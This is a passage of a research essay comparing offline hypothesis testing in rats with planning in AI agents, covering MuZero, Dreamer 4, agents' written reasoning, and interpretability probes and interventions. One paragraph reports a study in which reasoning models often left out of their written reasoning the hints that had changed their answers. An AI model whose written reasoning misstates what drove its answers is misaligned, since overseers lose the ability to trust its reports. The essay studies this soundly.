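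This is the best evidence that a rat can choose which distant place its hippocampus represents and sustain that representation. The same representation of a place also served two purposes, moving the rat and moving an object, so it has some response breadth. But both tasks were rewarded with the same kind of drink, so the result doesn't meet Papineau's requirement of different motives.

In the Jumper task, the rats were acting rather than testing an option. Representing a place moved the rat there at once, and the rat saw the result on the display instead of having to predict it. The activity was offline in that it did not require leg movements, but it still changed what the rat saw. The rat could also see the marker throughout, so the representation may not have been decoupled from the stimulus.

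In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025), rats earned rewards for activating representations of places that the experimenters had chosen, with no cue indicating which. The activity usually jumped straight to the chosen place, and when the target changed, the rats learned to produce a different representation. So rats can bring to mind a place that nothing in view suggests. The experiment doesn't show whether they do this when they have a decision to make, and Lai and colleagues say that nobody knows whether replay is under a rat's control.

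### Interfering with the activity

Recordings alone cannot show that a representation affects a choice, so researchers have to change the activity and observe the effect. *Optogenetic silencing of hippocampal inputs to the retrosplenial cortex causes a prolonged disruption of spatial working memory* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used light to silence the connections from the hippocampus to the retrosplenial cortex while animals did a task that required them to remember where they had just been. The animals' memory suffered, and they spent less time at the choice point than untreated animals (p = 0.02). The difference appeared before correct choices but not before mistakes. In earlier work with the same task, the researchers had interpreted a similar reduction in time as a sign that animals were choosing hastily, before they had finished processing.

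One would expect this result if the untreated animals were using the pause to consult the hippocampus, but also if they were using it to recall where they had been. The light silenced everything that passed along those connections, including the memory needed for the right answer, so the result cannot be attributed to the loss of sweeps into the arms.

*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema in rats* (2026) describes a more precisely timed intervention. While four rats slept or rested after learning something new, a device detected the hippocampal ripples that usually accompany replay and delivered a 0.3-millisecond electrical pulse to disrupt each one. The disruption interfered with the unusually fast learning that rats show when new material fits what they already know. Offline activity therefore affected behaviour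 later, through learning, which agrees better with the storage hypothesis than with the idea that a rat consults replay at the moment of choice.

A more telling experiment would cancel only the sweeps into the left arm, leave those into the right arm alone, and test whether the rat's choices shifted. It would also help to make the food in the left arm unpleasant, as in the devaluation experiments. A rat that uses its sweeps to predict outcomes should then avoid the left arm, but less reliably when the sweeps into it are cancelled. Cancelling sweeps selectively would be difficult because a sweep ends within a theta cycle of about 125 milliseconds, and the decoder that Lai and colleagues used needed at least 1.5 seconds of activity to estimate a place. An artificial agent is easier to test this way because a researcher can pause the program, alter one state and run the same decision again.

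## AI agents that simulate openly: search, imagined training and written reasoning

Researchers have to decode a rat's brain activity to learn whether the rat represents a place it might go next. Some AI agents don't require decoding, because their designers built the simulation as a separate part of the program or because the agents write out their predictions in words. The dispute is then about when and where the simulation must happen, since an agent might test its options only during training or keep its predictions in written text instead of inside itself.

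### One step of a search

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, looked ahead using the game rules its programmers supplied. MuZero is given no rules and instead learns a world model from its own games. Using this model, it matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

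MuZero's model has three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third uses a hidden state to estimate how likely MuZero is to choose each action (the prior) and how much reward will follow (the value). Training only requires hidden states to yield accurate predictions of rewards, values and choices, so they need not resemble the board.

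Before each decision, MuZero runs a number of simulations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari video games. Every simulation starts from the present situation and follows the action with the highest score:

score = Q + 1.25 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this action)

Q is the action's average result in the simulations so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P is its prior. The second term favours actions that look promising but have had few visits. (In the full formula, the 1.25 rises very slightly as visits accumulate.) Suppose that after 16 simulations of a simple video game the search stands like this:

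| Action | Prior P | Visits | Average result Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.6 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Right | 0.3 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Stay | 0.1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The next simulation goes right and continues until it reaches an untried action. There the model predicts a new hidden state and estimates its value. If the value is only 0.12, perhaps because the path leads into a trap, the average for going right falls to (5 × 0.60 + 0.12) / 6 = 0.52. Its score drops to 0.74, while the score for going left is now 0.78, so the following simulation goes left. After the simulations, MuZero picks an action according to how often each was visited.

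MuZero meets the conditions for testing an option, which were hard to establish in rats. It predicts the results of actions it has not taken, assesses and compares them, and chooses an action on that basis. It also keeps the predicted states separate from the real screen. Yet these states are not strongly decoupled in either sense. The current screen prompts the whole search, so the states are not stimulus-decoupled. They have response breadth because they help MuZero evaluate any available action, but they serve only one aim, a high score in one game. Papineau's criterion would exclude them.

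### Testing the moves it already favours

A search depends on the quality of its predictions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted with those the game would have given. The predictions were accurate over short stretches but less accurate over longer ones, even for the agent's usual play.

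He and colleagues then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games, by how likely the agent was to play it. The model's error grew as the sequences became less likely. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the same agents would learn later. These errors make it harder for the agent to improve, because a search cannot pick out a better policy if the model does not predict that it is better.

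One experiment tested how much the model could do without guidance, by giving every action the same prior and replacing the value estimates with random play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout this search failed completely. In Cart Pole it had some success, but much less than the same search using the game's true rules. The prior therefore not only saves time but also steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model's predictions are better.

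Inaccurate value estimates can also lead a search to worse actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) gave trained agents an exact simulator and had them examine all actions evenly, without the prior. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the agents did much worse than when they followed the prior alone. Because the simulator was exact, the fault had to lie in the value estimates, which were apparently unreliable for situations the agents would rarely have entered.

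MuZero's tests are thus most reliable for options it already favoured, but an agent most needs to test options it has never tried. An inaccurate test is still a test if its result decides the choice, and Craik had warned that every model breaks down somewhere. However, He and colleagues suspect that MuZero's model mainly gives it a more powerful way to compute values and policies, and contributes little to discovering better ones. The results for Go suggest that this may not hold for every game. Schrittwieser and colleagues let a trained MuZero search for up to ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training, and it performed about as well as AlphaZero, which searched using the true rules.

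### Searching to learn and searching to act

Hamrick and colleagues also tested when search matters. MuZero searches during training, to choose actions and to produce the targets its prior learns from, and again when it plays after training. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks and scored each version on a scale from 0% (random play) to 100% (the full program).

| Where MuZero searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
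|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| In training, to produce learning targets | 68.5% |
| In training, to choose actions | 66.7% |
| In training, for both purposes | 90.3% |
| In training for both purposes, and when playing afterwards | 100% |

An agent that had searched only in training reached about nine tenths of the full score when it played without search. Search during play was crucial in only two of the tasks, Go on a small board and Acrobot, in which the player swings a jointed pendulum upright. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found the same in Atari games, where a trained MuZero played well on its prior alone. They suggest that by the end of training the prior "has learned to internalise the benefits of search".

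So two copies of MuZero might play a game equally well even though only one of them tests its options as it plays. In that copy, the search does produce the move, because the program selects moves based on how often the search visited them. Its score shows only that, in most of these games, a method that used less computation would have produced moves nearly as good.

### Training in imagined sequences

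Agents in the Dreamer line do all their simulation before they act. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent trained in three phases to play the video game Minecraft. It learned from recordings and did not play the game during training.

1. A network learns to compress video frames and to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Most of the video can lack any record of the actions.
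2. The network gains two further outputs. For a given task, one predicts what the player in the recording did next, which makes it a policy that imitates people, and the other predicts the reward.
3. The policy practises inside the world model. Starting from a recorded moment, it picks an action, the model predicts what follows, the policy picks again, and so on. The reward output scores each imagined sequence, and a value output estimates what would come after its end.

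Suppose the value output for a situation is 0.40. In the last phase, training makes the action more likely if the imagined sequence comes to 0.55 and less likely if it comes to 0.30. Training uses only the direction of the difference, and a further term keeps the policy close to what it learned by imitating people. This phase is offline in both senses, since the policy receives no live input from the game and has no effect on it.

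Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 did substantially better than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from a hundred times as much data.

When Dreamer 4 plays, however, the policy computes an action from what has appeared on the screen, and the world model does not generate alternative futures. Likewise, a goalkeeper who has rehearsed penalties in his head for weeks may dive well because of that rehearsal, without considering the other side when he dives.

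Dreamer 4 tests hypotheses offline during training, when it predicts the results of actions it has not taken and changes its policy because of them. This is close to Dennett's idea that a Popperian creature gets its feedback from an inner environment. But Dreamer 4 uses this feedback to select a general way of playing, not to choose individual actions during a game. If it then meets a situation unlike any it imagined in training, it cannot try out a response before acting.

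If a researcher altered the predicted rewards so that diamonds counted for nothing, an agent that searched before each move could change course at once, provided the diamonds were within reach of its search. Dreamer 4 would keep digging until it had trained further in imagination, because its policy does not use the reward output during play. Similarly, the rats that had been trained for a long time kept pressing a lever for worthless food.

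Dreamer 4 also separates response-decoupling from testing. Its designers stopped information about the current task from flowing back into the world model, so its predictions depend on the player's actions and not on the goal. The same predictions can therefore serve every task, which brings them closer to Papineau's criterion than anything in MuZero. But unlike Dreamer 4, MuZero compares options when it chooses an action.

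### Thinking with something on the page

Agents built on language models often write down what they expect to happen. Clark provides the philosophical precedent in *Beyond the Flesh* (2005), where he argues that people often think about absent things by handling present ones. Someone planning a barn door might make a rough drawing and lay a small stick on it to show where a strut could go. Clark calls this a surrogate situation, a real structure that stands in for some aspect of what the person is thinking about. The door does not exist yet, but the carpenter can look, point and rearrange much as if it did. A surrogate also leaves out distracting detail and removes time pressure, since the carpenter can move the stick as slowly as needed.

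Clark counts words and other symbols as surrogates, and an experiment by Boysen and colleagues shows how they can help. Chimpanzees saw two bowls of fruit and had to point to the one that another chimpanzee would receive. They could not bring themselves to point to the smaller amount, even though doing so would have earned them the larger. They could do it when the fruit was replaced by numerals they had learned, which stood for the fruit but were less tempting.

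A language model produces text in small pieces, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose an agent writes "deleting this folder will also delete the backup" and then leaves the folder alone. The sentence was in its input when it chose, just as a warning on the screen would have been. By Gärdenfors's definition, the state that guided the choice was cued, so the text seems to be one more stimulus.

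An agent can test an option with a cued state. The sentence is present, but the event it describes has not happened, and writing the sentence may prevent it.

The more important difference is that another person worked out the prediction in the on-screen warning, whereas the agent's own network had to connect the folder with the backup when it wrote its sentence. Once the prediction is written down, the agent can compare it with a prediction about another action, much as a person uses paper for long division. The agent and its text together are therefore a plausible candidate for offline hypothesis testing, provided the sentence influences what the agent does next.

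### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

Removing the written reasoning usually makes agents worse. In *Dyna-Think*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a language model on the same successful runs by DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it acts, but removed the written reasoning from the runs for one copy. On 174 tasks from OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work such as editing files and changing settings, the copy trained with the reasoning succeeded 20.9% of the time and the copy trained without it 17.1%.

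*Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a model that uses tools to answer questions in mathematics, science and other fields. The model's training examples contained both free-form reasoning and short structured plans. Without the free-form reasoning, its accuracy fell from 66.6% to 46.8%.

These experiments show that producing the text helps, but not that the reasoning written in it is what helps, because a longer text also gives the network more steps in which to compute. A text can also leave out what decided the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints about the answer into test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1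 in 39%.

In the folder example, the best way to test whether the agent's written prediction guides it would be to change the prediction to "deleting this folder will leave the backup intact". If the agent then deletes the folder, the prediction was guiding it. If it still leaves the folder alone, either something else was guiding it or it has worked out the danger again. Leaving out the prediction altogether, as the training experiments did, is a much less precise test.

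### Does predicting outcomes help?

Written reasoning contains reminders, sums and summaries of the task as well as predictions. Yu and colleagues tried to isolate the predictions by having another model shorten DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to the parts that led to the chosen action and simulated its effects. A model trained on the shortened texts succeeded 22.6% of the time, slightly more than one trained on the full texts, and wrote about half as much.

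They then gave the model extra training in prediction. In the most successful version, GPT-4o compared the model's simulation of an action with what had happened and wrote a critique, such as a reminder to check first that a folder exists. The model learned to produce these critiques itself. Its success rate was 26.6%, against 23.2% for a model trained only on its own successful runs. GPT-4o also judged more of its simulations correct, 55.7% against 46.6%.

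Simulation and success therefore improved together, but it is less clear that one caused the other, because the critiques contained advice as well as predictions. Within each model, accurate simulation correlated with success on a task (0.32 to 0.45), but this may be because easy tasks are easier both to predict and to complete. The shortened texts kept only simulations of the action the agent went on to take, so an agent that learns from them may check and revise a single plan but gets little practice in comparing two.

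Deng and colleagues come closer to testing the predictions alone. Their model's plans alternate between states and actions, starting with the present situation, then a proposed step, its expected result and the next step. The model also learns to decide when a plan is worth making. When they replaced this structure with ordinary prose in the training examples, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.2%, or by about five of the 330 questions they used. This loss was much smaller than the loss from removing the free-form reasoning. But the free-form reasoning may have contained predictions of its own, so the experiment measures the benefit of writing predictions in a fixed form rather than the benefit of predicting.

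Further training with rewards for correct answers raised accuracy to 72.8%. The share of turns with plans of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9%, though the model planned hardly more often. This suggests that longer plans were useful, or at least harmless. Deng and colleagues did not check whether the expected results came true. The model that wrote the plans in the training examples could see how each run had continued, so its "predictions" were made with hindsight.

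### A perfect view of the future that hardly helped

In the clearest comparison of options, foresight made almost no difference. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 360 OSWorld tasks. At every step, a language model proposed three actions and a second copy of the model, the judge, chose one. Both had a tutorial for the task. In some versions, the judge also saw a written prediction of each action's result. In others, it saw the true result, because the researchers saved the computer's state, carried out each action, took a screenshot and restored the computer before the judge chose.

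| What the judge saw besides the tutorial | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Written prediction, one step ahead | 40.2% | 54.0% | 71.7% |
| True screenshots, one step ahead | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| True screenshots, three steps ahead | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

The smallest model did worse with written predictions, presumably because many of them were wrong. Inaccuracy cannot explain the other results in the table, because even the real screenshots, which no world model could improve on, added at most 1.3 points. Looking ahead did help when there was no tutorial. The tutorials had already explained what the right actions would do, so they served the same purpose as the metro map in Facchin's example.

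Nguyen and colleagues also found that in the failures, the judge often could not tell from a future screenshot whether the task was finished or even closer to completion. These agents had perfect predictions, but their choices barely improved. They lacked the reliable assessment of outcomes that Godfrey-Smith and Spurrett considered necessary.

### Planning first and planning on the way

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) compared writing a whole plan in advance with deciding on each action in turn. The 50 tasks included stacking blocks and finding suitable beds for hospital patients. In one condition, a language model read a description and wrote a complete plan without acting or receiving new observations. In the other, it acted step by step in a simulated environment, where it could check the current state at any time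 but failed the task if it tried something impossible. A hidden formal model of each task checked every action.

The best system solved 78% of the solvable tasks by planning in advance. All four models did worse when acting step by step, and the best result that way was 40%. Agents acting step by step could still have read the description, written a full plan and then carried it out, so the environment did not cause the gap. Instead, they committed to one action after another. They looked at the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, so they mostly relied on their own idea of what their earlier actions had done. Failing to look cannot fully explain the gap, because the models that planned in advance never looked at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents acted before they had a complete plan.

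Comparing alternatives explicitly did not help either. In Tree of Thoughts, the model wrote several continuations of a partial plan, scored them from 0 to 10 and kept the best two. This used about 22 times as much text as asking for a plan directly, and it lowered the success rate of three of the four models, including GPT-4o, which fell from 57.5% to 42.5%. The method resembles MuZero's search in outline, but MuZero had learned its values from the results of millions of moves, while these models had to score their own half-finished plans without being trained to do so.

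Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the systems recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. They gave up on a solvable task just once in 1,440 attempts. The four models were versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which do not reason at length before answering, so the figures are a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026. The comparison between planning first and planning on the way would be worth repeating with those agents.

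### Finding a hidden rule

Solving a rule-discovery task requires rejecting candidate rules that don't fit the examples. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave language models, including GPT-4, a few examples of a hidden rule and asked them to work out what it was. In one kind of puzzle, the rule changes one list of numbers into another. Suppose 4, 9, 2 becomes 9, and 7, 1, 8, 3 becomes 8. "Keep the second number" fits only the first example, while "keep the largest number" fits both.

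The model proposed several rules in words. The researchers turned each into a short computer program, ran it on the examples and told the model where the best candidate had failed, so it could propose a better one. With this help, the models were good at finding rules that fitted. The whole system tests hypotheses offline, since it works out what each rule predicts and discards those whose predictions fail, without trying anything new in the world. But the language model suggests and revises the rules, while an ordinary program derives the predictions and rejects the rules that fail.

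Qiu and colleagues then had the models apply their own rules to new examples without the program. The models did much worse and often gave answers that contradicted rules they had just proposed. Later models are much more capable, but the test is useful for any model because it checks whether the model uses its written hypothesis to make predictions. If a model writes "keep the largest number" and then answers with the second number, it is computing its answer from something other than that rule.

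## Plans hidden in neural networks trained to act or to predict text

Researchers have to look inside the network itself to explain an answer that does not follow from the model's written reasoning, or to find any plan made by an agent that writes nothing and has no built-in search. The agent's designers can inspect every number in its network, but training set those numbers, and none of them is labeled.

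### Reading a network and changing it

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to extract a particular piece of information from the activations. The most common kind, a linear probe, has a set of weights for each possible answer. It scores each answer by multiplying the activations by that answer's weights and adding the results, then picks the answer with the highest score.

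Suppose a network plays a box-pushing game. A researcher wants to use a probe to read from three of the network's activations whether the player will push a box left off a certain square or will never push one off it. The first row of the table shows the probe's calculation.

| | Activations | Score for "left" (weights 1, 0, 2) | Score for "never" (weights 0.5, 1, −1) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
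| Before the change | 2, −1, 0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | Left |
| After adding the "never" weights | 2.5, 0, −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Never |

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, although the hand doesn't use that information. The probe may also compute the answer itself, since a large enough classifier could learn to solve the puzzle from a picture of the board. To guard against this, researchers keep probes small and compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

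To test whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene by changing the network's activity and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the second row of the table, the researcher adds the probe's "never" weights to the activations, so the probe now reads "never". If the network relies on the same information, the player should leave the box alone. If the player still pushes it, either the network does not use that information or it has another copy that the researcher missed.

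### A puzzle-solver with no built-in model

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both methods on a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to look ahead.

The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate part for predicting what will happen next in the game. It learned from 250 million moves. It has three layers and runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before every move. Each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a particular square.

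Networks of this type play Sokoban better than MuZero, and better still when given extra time to compute. This looks like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network did plan, it would do so square by square. They trained probes to read two things about each square:

- whether the player will step onto it again, and if so, from which direction
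- whether the player will push a box off it, and if so, in which direction

The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The correct answers depend on what the player does later, so the researchers could label a game's squares only after it finished. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. The correct answer for most squares is "never", so they used a score that gives all five answers equal weight.

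Each of these probes had only 160 weights and took the activations for a single square as input, but they did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Adding the activations for neighbouring squares barely helped. The network therefore seems to store what will happen on a square in the activations for that square.

### How the plans form

Bush and colleagues drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and early in the game they often made up a complete solution. The plans contained mistakes, mostly about the player's own steps, but the network almost always corrected them later.

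Several paths grew at once over successive ticks, both forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. MuZero searches only forward from the present situation.

The network also replaced some paths. In one puzzle, the first arrows showed a box going down into a corridor and along it to a target. This route was short but would have failed, because the box would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from getting behind it to push it. Over the next few ticks, the network replaced it with a longer route that worked. In other puzzles, the researchers added a wall across an obvious route after the game had started, and the network found another route.

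Bush and colleagues tested the effect of extra computing time by making the player stand still for the first five moves of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The probes' readings matched the player's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. This shows only that the network was settling on what it would do, because the probes' score depends on what the player did and not on whether it was wise. Bush and colleagues interpret the result as the plans improving, and at least some of them probably did, since the network also solved more puzzles when it had this time.

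The researchers also examined copies of the network saved every million moves during the first 50 million moves of training. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional puzzles that copy solved when it was given extra time to compute. This fits the idea that the network uses the plans, but both measures could have risen simply because the network was getting better at the game.

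### Sending the player the long way round

The interventions provide stronger evidence. Bush and colleagues designed 25 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 25 in which it could push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to make 200 puzzles of each type. Without intervention, the player took the short route.

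The researchers then added the "never" weights at squares along the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the player solved the puzzle by the long way. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long path: probe weights | Random weights | Box takes the long route: probe weights | Random weights |
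|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random weights on the player's path varied greatly from one set to another. Apparently a strong enough disturbance along the short path could sometimes steer the network away from it, regardless of what the disturbance represented. That explanation works less well for the box's route in the third layer, where random weights almost never succeeded.

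The researchers put a direction at only one square of the long way, but in the examples they show, the network's arrows then traced a new plan along all of it. If the arrows merely recorded a decision made elsewhere in the network, changing them would not have redirected the player so reliably. The recordings from rats could not rule out this possibility.

### Whether the network tests its options

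The network meets some of the conditions for offline hypothesis testing. Its plans concern moves it has not yet made, and the interventions show that these plans affect which moves it makes. The arrows for boxes also predict how the board will change, not just the player's next step.

It is less clear whether the network assesses these predictions. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act under their influence. Their evidence for evaluation comes from examples like the corridor, many of them in puzzles built to make the plans easy to see. The network might have predicted that the player would get stuck, or it might have learned to weaken any arrow that leads into a corridor of that shape, without representing what would happen there. The probes cannot distinguish these explanations because they test for what the player will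 do, not what would have happened on a rejected route.

It is also uncertain whether the network compares routes. It replaced one route with another, but it could have done so without weighing the two against each other. A probe trained to read the predicted outcome of a rejected route would help test this. If researchers could change that prediction from "stuck" to "solved" and the network then kept the short route, they would have good evidence that it judges routes by their predicted results.

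The network's plans are not decoupled in either of the two main senses. They are not stimulus-decoupled, because the board prompts them and stays in view. They are not response-decoupled either, because the job of an arrow pointing left is to get the player to push the box left. The arrow both describes what will happen and directs it, much as Millikan says a human intention does. But the network can revise the arrows while the player stands still, so they are offline in the sense of being cut off from action.

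Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in a different type of network that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in any environment. Their main network is also unusually easy to study because each square of the board has its own place in the activations, whereas a language model's activations have no such layout.

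### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes piece by piece. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, used rhyming couplets to test whether one plans beyond the next piece. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The model's second line compared his hunger to that of "a starving rabbit".

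The researchers broke the model's activity into features, patterns that each correspond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, making phrases that introduce a comparison, such as "like a", more likely. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model reworded the line to suit another rhyme, "habit".

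They then chose 25 other poems at random and activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green". The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about moonlight, it normally ended its second line with "night", but with the "green" feature activated, it wrote about a green meadow instead.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) repeated the carrot test on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe its activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. At the line break, the description mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used the second copy to convert these edits into a change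 in the activations. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the model's most common rhymes. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about the hunger "of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The interventions are good evidence that the model often chooses a rhyme in advance. Although "rabbit" had not yet appeared, the choice was not stimulus-decoupled, because the mention of a carrot and the sound of "grab it" prompted it. Similarly, a termite hill prompts a chimpanzee to think of a fishing stick that is not in view.

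The state has response breadth, since activating "green" led to different lines in different poems. But it is not response-decoupled in Sterelny's sense, because its function is to bring about a particular ending rather than to track a fact about the world. It is more like a goal than a belief, and it might well meet Ward's standard for a directive representation, because it contributes to one outcome through many different wordings.

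Having a goal in advance is only part of testing options. The model had at least two candidate rhymes. To test them, it would have to predict how a line ending in each would turn out and select one based on that prediction. The experiments do not show that it did this. The model may have selected "rabbit" because it was the stronger association, then written a line that led up to it.

### Holding a concept while writing something else

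A planned rhyme eventually appears in the text, but a model can also represent something it never writes. In an experiment reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025), researchers told a Claude model to write a sentence while thinking about an unrelated concept. As the model wrote, they found activity corresponding to that concept, and the activity was stronger than when they told the model not to think about it.

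Reading a word leaves some trace in a model's activity, but both instructions named the concept, so the difference suggests that the model has some control over how strongly it represents that concept. The rats that learned to activate their representation of a distant place for a reward showed similar control.

Still, an instruction prompted the thought, which makes it cued in Gärdenfors's sense. It may not even meet Beck's weaker standard, which requires only that a state can outlast its stimulus. While a language model writes a sentence, the instruction remains in its input, and the model can use it again for every word. To show that the concept persists without its stimulus, researchers would have to remove the instruction and the activity the model has stored from reading it.

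The experiment is more informative about responses. A representation of aquariums would normally make a model more likely to write about aquariums, but here the model could keep the concept active while writing about something else. The state was therefore partly separated from its usual response, but response-decoupling in Sterelny's sense also requires that the state be able to inform other behaviour.

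Later work comes closer to showing this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models have a small set of internal representations they can describe when asked, control on request and use in flexible reasoning. Much more of their processing is automatic. Each of these representations corresponds to a word, but according to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a representation can be active without the model writing that word. The model can also solve problems silently when asked. This set of representations developed during training and was not designed.

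A representation that can support a report, a silent calculation and a choice of words has considerable response breadth. The method for finding these representations looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, so it may miss others that guide behaviour but are harder to report. A model can also represent a concept without making a prediction. If it silently represents "backup" while deciding whether to delete a folder, it might be predicting that the backup will disappear, or only registering that the folder contains one.

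### Decoding a language-model agent's next moves

Researchers can look for something more specific in an agent that has to reach a goal through a series of actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved through grids with walls to reach a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15. The model saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

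The researchers trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict the agent's next ten moves from its activations, then tested it on 300 others. The decoder had to predict all ten at once, so it could not use its guess for one move to work out the next. They applied it just before the agent began its written reasoning and just after it finished.

The best decoder predicted the first move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before the reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it. Random guessing among the four directions would be right 25% of the time. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more informative. The decoder got the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of runs and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time.

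Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent starts with a coarse plan and that reasoning shifts its activity towards the next move. But random guessing is a very low standard for longer sequences, because an agent crossing a grid often keeps going in the same direction. If it repeated its previous move 65% of the time, a decoder that got the first move right in 41.5% of runs and then kept predicting that same move would get all five moves right in 0.415 × 0.65⁴, or about 7.4%, of runs. That would match the actual decoder without any information about the later moves. Comparing the decoder with this simple rule would show how much of a plan the activations contain.

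The researchers also decoded a map of the grid. Before the reasoning began, a small neural network used as a probe correctly identified about 70% to 76% of the squares, depending on grid size. On the grid size where this probe did best, a linear probe identified only 39%. The map was vague about walls but usually showed the agent and the goal near their true positions.

On average, 58% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. This kind of evidence was missing for the robot that keeps driving into a dead end. However, many mistakes would look sensible on any map that put the goal slightly out of place. The agent's moves also matched the best moves on the real grid more often (87% on average) than the best moves on the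 decoded map (83%), so the probe had evidently missed something the agent was using.

The interventions also give reason for caution. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the agent's activations with ones from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Doing this in a single layer, at the text positions where they had read the map, did not change the agent's move. The move changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or immediately before the agent gave its move.

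This is a null result for the states that the probes read. They contained a readable map, but nothing shows that the agent used it there. The result does not rule out planning, since the network may spread the relevant information over many layers, so that changing one leaves enough of it intact. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, changing any one of the three layers was enough to redirect the player.

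Another of their tests suggests that predicted outcomes did not always guide the agent. When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent made few mistakes, but 75% of them were moves towards the key, and it picked the key up in 17% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the agent acted a little like a rat that keeps pressing a lever for worthless food.

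### How far to trust these measurements

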